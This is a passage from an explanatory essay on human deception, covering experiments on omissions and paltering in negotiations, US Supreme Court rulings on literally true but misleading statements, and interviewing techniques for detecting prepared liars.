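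These findings suggest that someone caught leaving something out can probably expect less blame than someone caught in a false statement, at least from people without a professional interest in the matter. It is less certain whether people also feel better about leaving something out than about lying. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in people's own choices. It also describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which a selfish division of money went through if the person did nothing. People let that happen more often when someone else could punish them, which looks more like avoiding blame than avoiding guilt.

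### When somebody asks

A follow-up question could undo the bracelet thief's omission, and sellers run the same risk. Suppose a woman is selling a used computer with a hard drive that keeps failing. If the buyer asks only about the screen, the memory and the price, she can answer honestly and never mention the drive. If he asks, "Is there anything wrong with the hard drive?", she has to admit the fault, lie, refuse to answer, or mislead him with a true reply.

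*Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation experiments on this choice, one with 80 people and the other with 74 pairs. Direct questions reduced deception overall, especially omissions, but they may have increased outright lies. Some people who would have kept quiet if nobody had asked apparently lied when asked, which left them with a false statement to remember and defend. Asking makes the buyer better off on average, but it may also get him a false assurance that he would not otherwise have received.

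The wording of the question also affects the answer. Schweitzer and Croson compared a direct question with no question at all, so their results can't show which kind of question works best. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues compared three kinds in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2018), which they illustrate with someone asking a landlord about the neighbors. "How are the neighbors?" is a general question. "The neighbors are quiet, right?" assumes there is no problem, and "How noisy are the neighbors?" assumes there is one.

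In two of their experiments, one involving face-to-face job recruitment meetings, people disclosed more unfavorable information when the question assumed a problem than when it was general or assumed that all was well. A further experiment traced this to people's impressions of the asker. A question that assumes a problem makes the asker seem well informed and likely to press the point, so an evasive answer looks riskier. For the same reason, the computer buyer would probably learn more by asking "What problems have you had with the hard drive?" than "It all works, doesn't it?" In the surveillance experiment, the equivalent question would have been "Who did he meet?"

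Minson and colleagues found that people thought worse of someone who asked such assertive questions about uncommon behavior. A buyer may accept that to get a working computer, but someone questioning a friend or a new colleague may not, so politeness leaves many omissions hidden that a single blunt question would expose.

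## Misleading with true statements: negotiation experiments

In an interview, Jim Lehrer asked Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky in the past tense: "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton denied the affair in the present tense. He could no longer rely on silence, and a plain "no" would have been false. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, quote his later explanation that he "didn't want to lie."

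*Artful Paltering*, by Rogers and colleagues, opens with this exchange and credits the concept to a 2009 book chapter by Schauer and Zeckhauser. Rogers's team, which included Zeckhauser, tested the concept in two pilot studies and six experiments, nearly all about buying and selling. They measured moral discomfort, profit and damage to reputation, but not mental effort.

### How often negotiators say they palter

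The team asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about their own use of omissions, palters and outright lies.

| What the executives said | Omission | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| They used it in some or most negotiations | 57% | 52% | 21% |
| They thought of it as honest | 23% | 32% | 5% |
| They used it to get a better deal | 91% | 88% | 84% |

The executives were more than twice as likely to admit to regular paltering as to regular lying. Some of that gap may come from embarrassment, since an outright lie is the hardest of the three forms of deception to admit, even in a questionnaire.

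The managers' answers about honesty also depend on how the researchers asked. In a 2014 working paper, Rogers and colleagues described an earlier survey that asked 65 managers on a similar course whether they were being honest when they paltered, and 80 percent said yes. The later survey asked whether they were being honest when they misled the other side by paltering, and only 32 percent said yes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but managers probably feel better about paltering when they think about the true statement than when they think about the false impression.

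The executive survey needs extra caution because one of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. *Attack of the 50 foot research assistants* (2023), a blog post about a different paper of hers, reports that critics had found problems in the data of four articles she co-wrote. *Artful Paltering* was not one of the four. Her co-authors on many papers then publicly disclosed where their data had come from.

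On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, the page about *Artful Paltering*, Michael Norton, Todd Rogers and Maurice Schweitzer all say that Gino was involved in collecting data only for the executive survey. Richard Zeckhauser says he doesn't know whether she was involved in collecting data for any of the studies. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

If the survey's figures turned out to be wrong, the paper would lose its evidence of how common paltering is among experienced negotiators, but the experiments would still be evidence of what happens when people palter. This page covers only the published paper, so it leaves open who collected the 65 managers' answers.

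### Selling a car that sometimes won't start

In the first main experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car. The car had failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. It also drove smoothly, and the week before it had started without trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A buyer emailed to ask whether it had ever had problems.

One group could tell the truth about the breakdowns or lie and say the car had never had problems. The other group could tell the truth or palter by describing the smooth drive and the cold start. Anyone who made the sale earned a $1 bonus. The researchers set the chance of a sale at 30 percent for the truth, 60 percent for the palter and 80 percent for the lie, so the average bonus was $0.30, $0.60 and $0.80, respectively.

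Although lying paid better, 71 percent of people who could palter did so, compared with 55 percent of those who could lie. People also rated paltering as more ethical than lying (4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 1.39). When the researchers took these ratings into account, the gap in choices disappeared. This fits the idea that people palter more because it causes them less moral discomfort. However, people gave the ratings after choosing, so those who had just paltered had a reason to rate it generously.

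Each person in this experiment chose between the truth and one alternative, either a palter or a lie. The result shows that more people depart from the truth when the alternative is a palter than when it is a lie, but not how much money people would give up to avoid lying. The working paper reports two earlier runs. When the palter and the lie gave the same 60 percent chance of a sale, 73 percent paltered and 56 percent lied. When the lie gave a 90 percent chance and the palter still gave 60 percent, 61 percent paltered and 48 percent lied. The gap is similar in all three runs, but the higher chance of a sale did not produce more liars, so the size of the reward seems to have mattered little.

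The buyer in these experiments was fictional, and a random number generator determined whether the car sold. Participants therefore deceived nobody and probably felt less discomfort than real sellers would.

Alempaki and colleagues used real listeners in three preregistered experiments with 3,615 people. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments picked a color. A "sender" usually saw it, and a "receiver" did not. The receiver earned £2 for guessing the color correctly and £1 otherwise. The sender earned £2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the true color, so a sender who saw blue had a reason to deceive. Each sender, like the car sellers, could tell the truth or use one kind of deception.

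One group could lie that the segment was red. Another could say that it "was more likely to be RED than BLUE," which was true before the spin but misleading from someone who had seen the result. After allowing for senders' beliefs and backgrounds, Alempaki and colleagues found that senders were 13 percentage points more likely to deceive with this partial truth than with the direct lie, and 12.5 points more likely to deceive by staying silent. Senders who could falsely claim not to know the color deceived only slightly more often than those who could lie directly, and that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that people were avoiding making a false statement.

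The risk of exposure also affected senders' choices. A receiver who trusted a direct lie could work out from his payment that the sender had lied. After a partial truth he could not be sure, because some senders really hadn't seen the segment. In the second experiment, the researchers warned senders that the receiver would learn whether they had seen the segment. The gap between partial truths and direct lies narrowed but did not close.

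### Selling land for less than it is worth

To find out whether palters work as well as lies, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each play the seller in a face-to-face negotiation over a piece of land. The buyer was a trained research assistant posing as another participant. Sellers knew that the land would be worth $36–44 million for ordinary homes, $44–52 million for luxury condominiums and more than $60 million for commercial development. They also knew that the buyer ran a firm that built homes, but not that the buyer planned a commercial development.

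The instructions prompted every seller to ask about the buyer's plans for the land. Some buyers answered truthfully that they planned to develop it commercially, and others lied that they planned to build homes. The rest paltered by talking about the firm's past, beginning with, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

Each side then privately wrote down a price. The seller gave the lowest price he would accept, and the buyer always offered $60 million. If the seller's price was lower, the land sold at the midpoint of the two. Sellers earned a real bonus of 50 cents for every million dollars above $38 million. After rating the buyer, they opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's true plan and then rated the buyer again.

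| Sellers' responses | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price they would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Believed the plan was commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Trust in the buyer before the envelope (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Buyer's honesty after the envelope (1–7) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The palter misled almost as many sellers as the lie did. The midpoint rule shows what that was worth to the buyers. With the average minimum prices, the sale prices come to:

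Truth: (53.6 + 60) / 2 = $56.8 million

Palter: (46.5 + 60) / 2 ≈ $53.2 million

Lie: (45.2 + 60) / 2 = $52.6 million

Paltering saved a buyer about $3.6 million, and lying saved about $4.2 million. Hearing the palter reduced a seller's bonus from about $9.40 to about $7.60.

The palter was easy to believe because sellers already knew that the firm built homes and only had to keep assuming it. A palter that had to change someone's mind might do worse. In Alempaki's third experiment, which tested receivers, direct lies were more persuasive than partial truths. But the partial truth there, "more likely to be RED", openly leaves room for doubt, whereas a remark about past projects sounds like an answer to the question. The research assistants also knew which answer they were giving, which may have affected their manner.

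### When the seller finds out

Before opening the envelope, sellers trusted the three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterward, on seven-point scales, trust fell by 1.85 points for palterers and 2.24 for liars, and willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again fell by 2.11 for palterers and 2.12 for liars. Rogers and colleagues conclude that paltering, once exposed, damages a buyer's reputation about as much as lying does.

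The experiment had about 27 sellers in each group, too few to show that paltering and lying do equal damage. Sellers rated the palterers 0.66 points more honest than the liars. The difference was not significant, but the margin of error runs from a rating 0.2 points lower than the liars' to one 1.5 points higher.

In a second experiment, 155 people online imagined the same sale and the later discovery. They rated the palterer and the liar almost equally unethical, at 4.49 and 4.45 out of 7, and a truthful buyer at 3.58. FORRT's public record of replications lists one replication of the paper by Rogers and colleagues. It repeated this comparison and again found no significant difference between the palterer and the liar.

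That replication was a student's course project, one of 176 from a graduate class at Stanford that Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) collected in *Eleven years of student replication projects*. They judged 49 percent of the projects successful. The students had ten weeks and small budgets, and their samples were typically somewhat smaller than the originals. Those limits usually make a finding harder to repeat, but they can make a finding of no difference easier to repeat, because a small study is likely to miss a modest difference. The record lists no replication of the car or land experiments.

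By contrast, a study that Rogers and colleagues reported in 2014 but left out of the published paper found that people rated a palterer as more honest than a liar. The researchers gave 385 people one of two transcripts of a land negotiation, identical except for two of the buyer's answers. After learning the buyer's real plan, readers rated the palterer's honesty at 3.4 out of 7 and the liar's at 2.2. This is a large difference, with a *d* of about 0.8 based on the reported standard deviations.

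The researchers took this to mean that outsiders are more lenient than victims, much as readers of the car-accident story judged Ellen's silence less harshly than her false statement. But some of the readers had prepared to play the seller in the same negotiation and might have been expected to take the seller's side. They too rated the palterer as more honest than the liar, by 3.2 to 2.1. Honesty ratings in the face-to-face negotiation also leaned toward the palterer. Victims probably resent a palter, but perhaps not quite as much as a lie.

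### How palterers judge themselves

Rogers and colleagues tested how far palterers and their targets disagree about the palterer's ethics by splitting 258 people into sellers and buyers of the unreliable car. After the sellers misled buyers with the cold-start answer, both groups rated the seller's honesty, trustworthiness and deceptiveness. On a seven-point ethics score combining these ratings, the sellers gave themselves 3.42 and the buyers gave them 2.49 (*d* = 0.64).

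The sellers rated themselves higher than the buyers rated them, but still below the midpoint of the scale, so they did not think they had behaved well. They also had an excuse, because the researchers had steered them toward paltering. The researchers asked which answer would earn the most for someone unwilling to say anything untrue, and repeated the question to anyone who picked the honest answer. The six sellers who still picked it had to imagine that they had paltered.

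The researchers saw a similar disagreement when 98 pairs negotiated over the land in an online chat. They told 47 buyers to palter if the seller asked about their plans and 51 to answer honestly. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it 2.8. But the buyers told to answer honestly also rated themselves higher than their sellers did, at 6.1 versus 4.6. The gap was about 0.7 points larger in the palter group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

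Some of the sellers' suspicion of the "honest" buyers was justified. Of the 51 buyers in this group, ten paltered anyway and four lied, a total of 27 percent. Rogers and colleagues say that 49 percent behaved dishonestly, but that figure counts everyone who was not recorded as telling the truth, including eight buyers whose sellers never asked.

The last experiment tested whether a direct question makes paltering feel worse. All 255 participants played the car's seller, and the buyer always said he assumed the engine had problems. In one version he asked only about dents, and in the other he also asked whether his assumption about the engine was correct. The sellers then read that they had given the usual answer about the cold start.

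Those who had faced the direct question rated themselves as less ethical (2.74 against 3.41, *d* = 0.42) and felt more obliged to say something about the engine (*d* = 0.37). The paper's summary describes this as a finding about how targets see palters, but every participant rated their own conduct. The experiment therefore shows that a direct question adds to the palterer's moral discomfort, but doesn't show whether it makes the victim angrier.

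The added discomfort may not stop sellers from paltering, though. In the first car experiment, the buyer asked directly, and 71 percent of the sellers who could palter still did.

### Whether paltering puts the deal at risk

Rogers and colleagues also claim that paltering makes negotiators more likely to walk away with no deal. Their evidence comes from the online chat, where 7 of the 47 pairs with a buyer told to palter failed to agree (15 percent), compared with 1 of the 51 pairs with a buyer told to be honest (2 percent). The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.019), but it is based on eight failures. One more failure among the honest pairs would have raised the *p*-value to about 0.06, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

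The result is also weaker if one sorts the buyers by what they actually said. Among pairs in which the seller asked about the plans, 6 of the 48 buyers who paltered ended without a deal (12.5 percent), as did 2 of the 28 who told the truth (7 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that this comparison is biased too, because people who palter after being told to be honest may be a different sort of negotiator. Comparing buyers by instruction is therefore the better test of cause and effect, but it also includes the effects of anything else the instruction changed, such as how evasive a buyer was about other questions.

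The other negotiations don't support the claim. In the face-to-face experiment, the buyer always offered $60 million, so nearly every seller was bound to reach a deal. Three sellers asked for more, which under the rules would have meant no sale, and all three had heard the truth. In the 2014 working paper, the team reported a second online negotiation with 156 pairs, two extra minutes and a $0.50 bonus for reaching any agreement. Only one pair failed to agree, and its buyer was in the honest group.

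It isn't obvious why paltering would prevent a deal. A seller who believes the land is only good for homes will accept less for it, so the two sides should find it easier to agree. The researchers suggest that sellers may have distrusted evasive buyers. Or buyers who had hidden the land's value may have held out for a lower price until the eight-minute limit ran out. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

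In the first chat, the palter group failed to reach a deal more often than the honest group. Palter buyers who did reach a deal made $1.6 million, or 16 percent, more than honest buyers who did. When failed negotiations were counted as zero, the two groups earned almost the same, $10.6 million and $10.5 million. In the second chat, where almost everyone reached a deal, the palter group earned $13.0 million and the honest group $10.5 million. If paltering increases the risk of no deal, a 50-cent bonus seems to be enough to remove that risk.

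### The effort of finding a true sentence

A seller who lies about the car can say "no problems" without much thought. To palter, he needs a true statement about the car that will lead the buyer to the wrong conclusion without mentioning the breakdowns. This seller could say that the car had started in the cold the week before, but if it hadn't, he might have had nothing suitable to say. Clinton could palter only because the relationship had ended, and the bracelet thief only because he spent most Saturdays in the café.

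A palter may therefore take more thought at the moment of speaking than a plain lie, unless the seller expects the question and finds a true but misleading answer in advance.

The paltering experiments can't test this because the researchers came up with the misleading true statements themselves. They wrote the answer for the car sellers, coached the research assistants, and gave the online buyers, who typed their own messages, an example sentence about past projects.

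*Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) reports a brain-imaging study in which people played a game against an opponent they could try to mislead. Sometimes players told the truth because they expected the opponent to disbelieve it. The 23 people in the analysis took an average of 2.57 seconds to tell the plain truth, 2.82 to lie and 3.09 to deceive with the truth. Both kinds of deception were reliably slower than honesty. The difference between the two was not significant, but with so few people the study could have missed a real one.

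*Sophisticated Deception in Junior Middle School Students*, a study of adolescents' electrical brain activity, likewise found that intending to deceive raised the demand for mental control more than saying something false did. If that holds generally, a misleading true statement takes more effort than an honest one, even when the words are the same.

In both studies, players had to guess whether the opponent would believe them, then tell the truth hoping he would not. A palterer wants to be believed, so neither study involved paltering in the usual sense. The players also didn't have to compose a sentence. A better test would give sellers a page of true facts about a car, have a buyer ask about its problems, and compare how long the sellers took to answer when told to lie, palter or be honest. Some sellers should get a page without a convenient fact to mislead with, such as that the car starts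 in the cold, to see how many resort to lying.

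## How United States courts treat true but misleading answers

People tend to resent being misled by a true statement almost as much as being lied to, but American courts often treat the two very differently. Lying under oath can lead to prison, while a true answer that misleads just as well may carry no penalty. In three unanimous Supreme Court decisions about when such answers carry a penalty, the outcome depended on the wording of a particular law.

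### A company account in Zurich

Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe and kept bank accounts there, including 37 in five countries in 1962. In 1966 he testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing about the company's assets. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

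That was true too, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000. The lawyer moved on to ask about accounts in other people's names.

Bronston's reply, like Clinton's present-tense denial, was a palter that answered a slightly different question. Prosecutors charged him with perjury, which then carried up to five years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him for an answer that was literally true but false in context, and they did. A divided appeals court upheld the conviction.

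In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. The perjury statute punishes a witness who "states" something "which he does not believe to be true." Bronston believed everything he stated and disbelieved only the implication that he had never had a Swiss bank account of his own. The Court held that implying something is not stating it. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably draw the implication, but he would not base a perjury conviction on it.

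Burger put the burden on the questioner partly because a follow-up question was such an easy remedy. Asking "Did you personally ever have one?" would have forced Bronston to reveal the account, refuse to answer or commit perjury. Burger also worried about honest witnesses, who often give answers that don't fit the question because they are nervous, embarrassed or confused. If a jury could convict them for seeming to mislead on purpose, they might be afraid to testify. *Perjury Cases*, the Justice Department's archived guidance for federal prosecutors, accordingly says that the jury considers whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to divert the questioner.

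The government had proposed a narrower rule, under which evasive answers would count as perjury only if they asserted one fact and so implied the denial of another. It argued that such answers are especially likely to mislead because a listener expects a reply to be relevant, so on hearing about the company's account he assumes that Bronston had none himself. The Court answered that this argument depends on the questioner noticing that the reply doesn't fit the question, and a lawyer who notices should ask again.

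This is the weakest step in the opinion, because people can infer the "no" without noticing that nobody said it. Paltering buyers misled nearly all the sellers in the face-to-face land negotiation. A trained cross-examiner should do better than those sellers, who were students, but Bronston's questioner did not.

The literal-truth defense, the rule that protected Bronston, has a limit. The trial judge had given the example of a witness who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. In a footnote, the Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because an answer's truth depends on the question it purports to answer. "Five" sounds like a complete reply, whereas a questioner could notice that a remark about the company leaves the question about Bronston unanswered. The defense therefore protects mainly evasions that an alert listener has some chance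 of catching.

### One loan out of three

Patrick Daley Thompson, who later became a Chicago alderman, borrowed $110,000 from a local bank in 2011 to invest in a law firm. He borrowed another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting its loans. In February 2018 a company working for the FDIC billed Thompson for $269,120.58, the $219,000 he had borrowed plus about $50,000 in interest.

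Thompson phoned the company and said he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from." He said he had borrowed money but thought it was $110,000. Six days later he spoke to two FDIC contractors. According to their notes, he mentioned borrowing $110,000 for "home improvement."

Section 1014 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted Thompson on two counts, one for each call. He argued that he had in fact borrowed $110,000 and had just not mentioned the other $109,000. The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the Chicago region, did not decide whether his statements were true, because they read the law as covering misleading statements too. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighboring states, had ruled in 2013 that the law did not cover them, so whether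 a misleading statement was a crime could depend on where the case was brought.

In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court settled the disagreement in favor of the narrower reading. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that "false" means "not true," and that some misleading statements are true. For example, a tennis player who says she "won the championship" when her opponent forfeited is telling the truth, though listeners may think she won a contested match. A surgeon who tells a patient he has done a hundred of these operations is also telling the truth, even if 99 of the patients died.

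The government noted that dictionaries also define "false" as "deceitful" and that the law covers "any" false statement. Roberts replied that a law about "any Ford owner" doesn't apply to everyone with a car. He also pointed out that Congress has prohibited "false or misleading" statements in many other federal laws, where "misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered it. Congress assembled section 1014 in 1948 from 13 older provisions, none of which used the word "misleading."

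The Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's statements false in context, so the ruling did not clear him. Thompson conceded that context matters, and accepted that the same reply would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000.

Justice Samuel Alito illustrated the point in a separate opinion. A mother finds only crumbs on a plate that held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The daughter, who ate all 12, says, "I ate three." That is literally true, but in context she is claiming that she ate only three, which is false. Thompson's first call seems closer to this example than to Bronston's testimony. Nobody is recorded as asking how much he had borrowed, but he was disputing a bill and gave his figure as if it were the right one.

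If the notes are accurate, Thompson's remark about home improvement was a plain embedded lie, since the money went to the law firm. He never argued that it was true. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought there was little left to decide on either count. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict only if Thompson made the false statements charged, without mentioning misleading ones, so in Jackson's view they had already found his statements false. According to Law360's running news file on the case, *Patrick D. Thompson, Petitioner v. United States*, several justices had seemed to doubt at the hearing that he would win even under the narrower standard.

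By then Thompson had already completed most of his sentence. He served four months in prison in 2022, followed by a year of supervised release. Courthouse News reports that the court also ordered him to pay the FDIC the roughly $50,000 in interest. The sentence also covered tax offenses that were not part of the Supreme Court case.

### A child who ate a whole cake

Bronston and Thompson had made statements, but in the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors accused a company of saying nothing.

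Macquarie owned a business whose large terminals stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent. Moab, an investor, sued, alleging that the oil was the terminals' largest product and that Macquarie had concealed this.

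A regulation called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their income. Moab argued that breaking this requirement was enough for investors to sue under Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule bans making untrue statements and leaving out important facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

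Justice Sonia Sotomayor concluded that someone must make a statement before an omission can make it misleading. Her opinion for the Court distinguishes a pure omission, in which a speaker says nothing and the situation gives the silence no particular meaning, from a half-truth, which is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. A child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake commits a pure omission. If he tells them he had dessert, he tells a half-truth, and the rule would require him to add that the dessert was a whole cake.

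In Sotomayor's other example, from contract law, a man selling land tells the buyer that there may be two new roads near the property, but not that a third might run through it. The car seller with the cold-start answer did something similar, and a real buyer might have a claim against him. Most palters would probably count as half-truths, since they work by leaving out the fact that would correct the listener's impression.

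Investors can still sue under section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 if a company leaves a required fact out of its registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public. The SEC can also enforce Item 303. Moab argued that Macquarie had told half-truths too, but the Court declined to decide whether it had, or to say exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth. Companies publish many statements, so later cases may depend on how closely a statement must relate to the missing fact to count as a half-truth.

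Lawyers at Labaton advise colleagues who represent investors to search public sources for such statements. They also warn that the ruling may encourage companies to keep quiet about troubling topics, leaving financial analysts to ask pointed questions. That worry is reasonable, since people in the negotiation experiments disclosed less when nobody asked.

### Three cases and the laws that might have applied

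| | Bronston | Thompson | Macquarie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of deception | Palter | Palter, or a false statement if judged in context | Alleged omission |
| What was said | His company once had a Swiss account | He had borrowed $110,000 | Nothing about the sulfur limit |
| What was hidden | His own Geneva account | Two later loans totaling $109,000 | The threat to a product its terminals stored |
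| Outcome | Perjury conviction reversed | Sent back to decide whether the statements were false | Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone |
| Law that would have reached it | Perjury law, if he had denied the account outright; fraud law, if he had used such an answer to cheat someone | Section 1014, if the statements were false in context; otherwise a law that also covers misleading statements | Item 303, enforced by the SEC, if it required disclosure; section 11(a), if the fact was required in a registration statement |

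### Whether literal truth rewards careful deceivers

Critics object that literal-truth rules favor people who choose their words well. Bronston could have faced five years in prison for a false "no", while his remark about Zurich carried no penalty, even though either answer would have hidden the Geneva account. The true but misleading answer reduced his legal risk, but a creditor could still find the bank records just as easily.

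A University of Alabama law student's note on the loan case, *Thompson v. United States* (2026), agrees with the result but similarly warns that convictions under section 1014 could become extremely difficult if lower courts focus on the literal words and ignore the conversation around them. The note recommends Alito's approach, in which a judge or jury asks what the speaker was claiming in context. Under that approach, the girl's statement about the cookies would be false, but the surgeon's would not.

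Other areas of law are stricter. The Court acknowledged in Bronston's case that fraud law punishes people who deliberately use selected truths to create a false impression. The laws Roberts listed as covering "misleading" as well as "false" statements include a criminal provision on consumer product labeling and a 1938 act on food, drugs and cosmetics. Literal accuracy may therefore not protect a seller whose label misleads customers.

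Defenders of the literal rule reply that criminal laws should give clear notice of what they forbid. The student's note supports the narrow reading of section 1014 partly because of the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Roberts, however, relies on the wording of the statute and never mentions that rule in his opinion. The student also fears that a broader reading would make criminals of borrowers who accidentally leave something out. That fear seems exaggerated, because the law applies only to people who speak "knowingly" and in order to influence a decision. Still, a borrower who gave an incomplete answer in good faith might have to persuade a jury of that good faith.

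They also reply that cross-examination is a better remedy than prosecution. In Bronston's case, the Court quoted Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, on why France punished perjury with death and England only with the pillory. He thought false witnesses were less dangerous in England because the accused could call his own witnesses.

This reply's strength depends on whether the listener can ask questions. Bronston faced a lawyer whose job was to press him. A person reading a product label or a company's annual report cannot question the speaker, who alone decides what to include. The Court gave this reason for treating fraud more strictly than testimony. Thompson's case fits this reasoning less well, because he chose his own words on the phone to people who could not put him under oath, although the FDIC had records to check them against. His best argument was the wording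 of the statute, which Congress could change by adding "or misleading" to section 1014.

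## Questions a prepared liar did not expect

In Bronston's case, the Supreme Court relied on lawyers to expose evasive answers with follow-up questions. These work less well on someone who has anticipated them. Foerster's participants had a ready-made alibi and gave it faster than they told the truth.

Researchers have therefore looked for unanticipated questions, which an interviewee is unlikely to have prepared for but could answer if his account were true. A liar who gets one has to invent an answer while the interviewer waits, so his preparation no longer saves him mental effort. His answer may also contradict something he or a partner says, making him more likely to be caught.

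### Two friends and a lunch

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested unexpected questions on pairs of people. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, and the others only pretended to. Every pair had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant, then asked about the layout (where were the closest diners?) and timing (who finished eating first?). The interviewer also asked each person to sketch the room.

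The researchers compared the partners' answers because an investigator could do the same without knowing any facts. Someone who has never seen the restaurant can learn little from one answer about the closest diners, but can check whether two answers agree. The blog of the law firm Bennett & Bennett (2009), which quotes the paper, reports that investigators with several statements already look mainly at consistency and treat it as a sign of truth. But the only earlier study of pairs found that liars were more consistent than truth tellers, probably because they had agreed on a story beforehand.

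Partners who have not foreseen a question must each guess the answer alone. Suppose a question has four plausible answers, and an honest diner remembers the right one 80 percent of the time. Two honest friends would then give the same answer about 65 percent of the time, including the few occasions when they make the same mistake:

0.8 × 0.8 + 3 × (0.2 / 3)² ≈ 0.65

Two liars guessing at random would match 25 percent of the time. Over five questions, the honest pair would agree on about 3.3 answers and the liars on about 1.3. Real liars would probably match more often, because both would picture a typical restaurant.

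Agreement on the expected questions did not separate the pairs any better than chance. The other answers did.

| What the researchers compared | Truthful pairs classified correctly | Lying pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the layout | 60% | 80% |
| Drawings of the restaurant | 80% | 75% |

Questions about timing seem to have helped less. In a later overview, also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues say that the layout questions and drawings surprised people and that these were the answers that differed.

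The layout answers made 40 percent of the honest pairs look like liars, since two friends can easily remember a room differently. A reader of the law firm's blog calculated that if only 10 percent of people lied to the police, 82 percent of the people the layout questions flagged as liars would be honest. For the drawings, the figure would be about 71 percent.

Later studies have mostly supported the result. According to the review *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, they include experiments with children and with groups describing plans. In one exception, truthful groups were more consistent on the expected questions too.

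### Whether an interviewer notices

The percentages from the restaurant came from comparing recorded answers afterward. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether an interviewer could do as well during the interview. They sent 60 students across a university campus to collect boxes from a remote building, while another 60 read the instructions and had five minutes to prepare a false account of the same errand. Ten doctoral students each interviewed 12 people without knowing who had run the errand.

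Every interview began with five ordinary questions. The next five were more ordinary questions, questions about how the person had planned the errand, or questions about layout and timing.

| Last five questions | Truth tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| About planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| About layout and timing | 75% | 55% | 65% |

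Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unanticipated questions did not help interviewers, since overall accuracy was never reliably better than guessing. That may be too pessimistic about questions on layout and timing. Liars fooled the interviewers in 80 percent of the ordinary interviews but in 45 percent of those that included such questions. Each figure rests on only 20 interviews, too few to establish or rule out a benefit of this size.

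The interviewers also could not compare one person's answers with another's, the method that had worked in the restaurant. Other people who read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions were unanticipated, especially questions about layout and timing. Unlike an interviewer, a reader can go back over an answer and does not have to think of the next question.

In the experiment, unanticipated questions took more mental effort from truth tellers as well as liars, contrary to the usual explanation that surprise makes the interview harder only for liars. When interviewees rated the difficulty from 1 to 7, liars averaged 4.47 and truth tellers 2.32, but unanticipated questions raised both groups' ratings by about the same amount. If these questions expose liars, it may be because invented answers are more likely to be wrong, whether or not they are harder to produce.

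### Telling the story backward

Making a prepared story harder to tell can also undo the benefits of preparation. In *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007), 40 students played the board game Connect 4 with someone secretly working for the researchers. During the game, one person came in to wipe a blackboard and another to look for a wallet. Another 40 students took £10 from the wallet, read a summary of what the players had experienced, and then had to claim that they had been playing the game.

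A uniformed police officer then asked everyone for a full account. Half of each group had to tell it backward, starting with their arrival in the interview room.

| Average per person | Truth tellers, normal order | Liars, normal order | Truth tellers, reverse order | Liars, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of things heard | 6.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Details of place and time | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
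| Words per minute | 163 | 169 | 164 | 142 |

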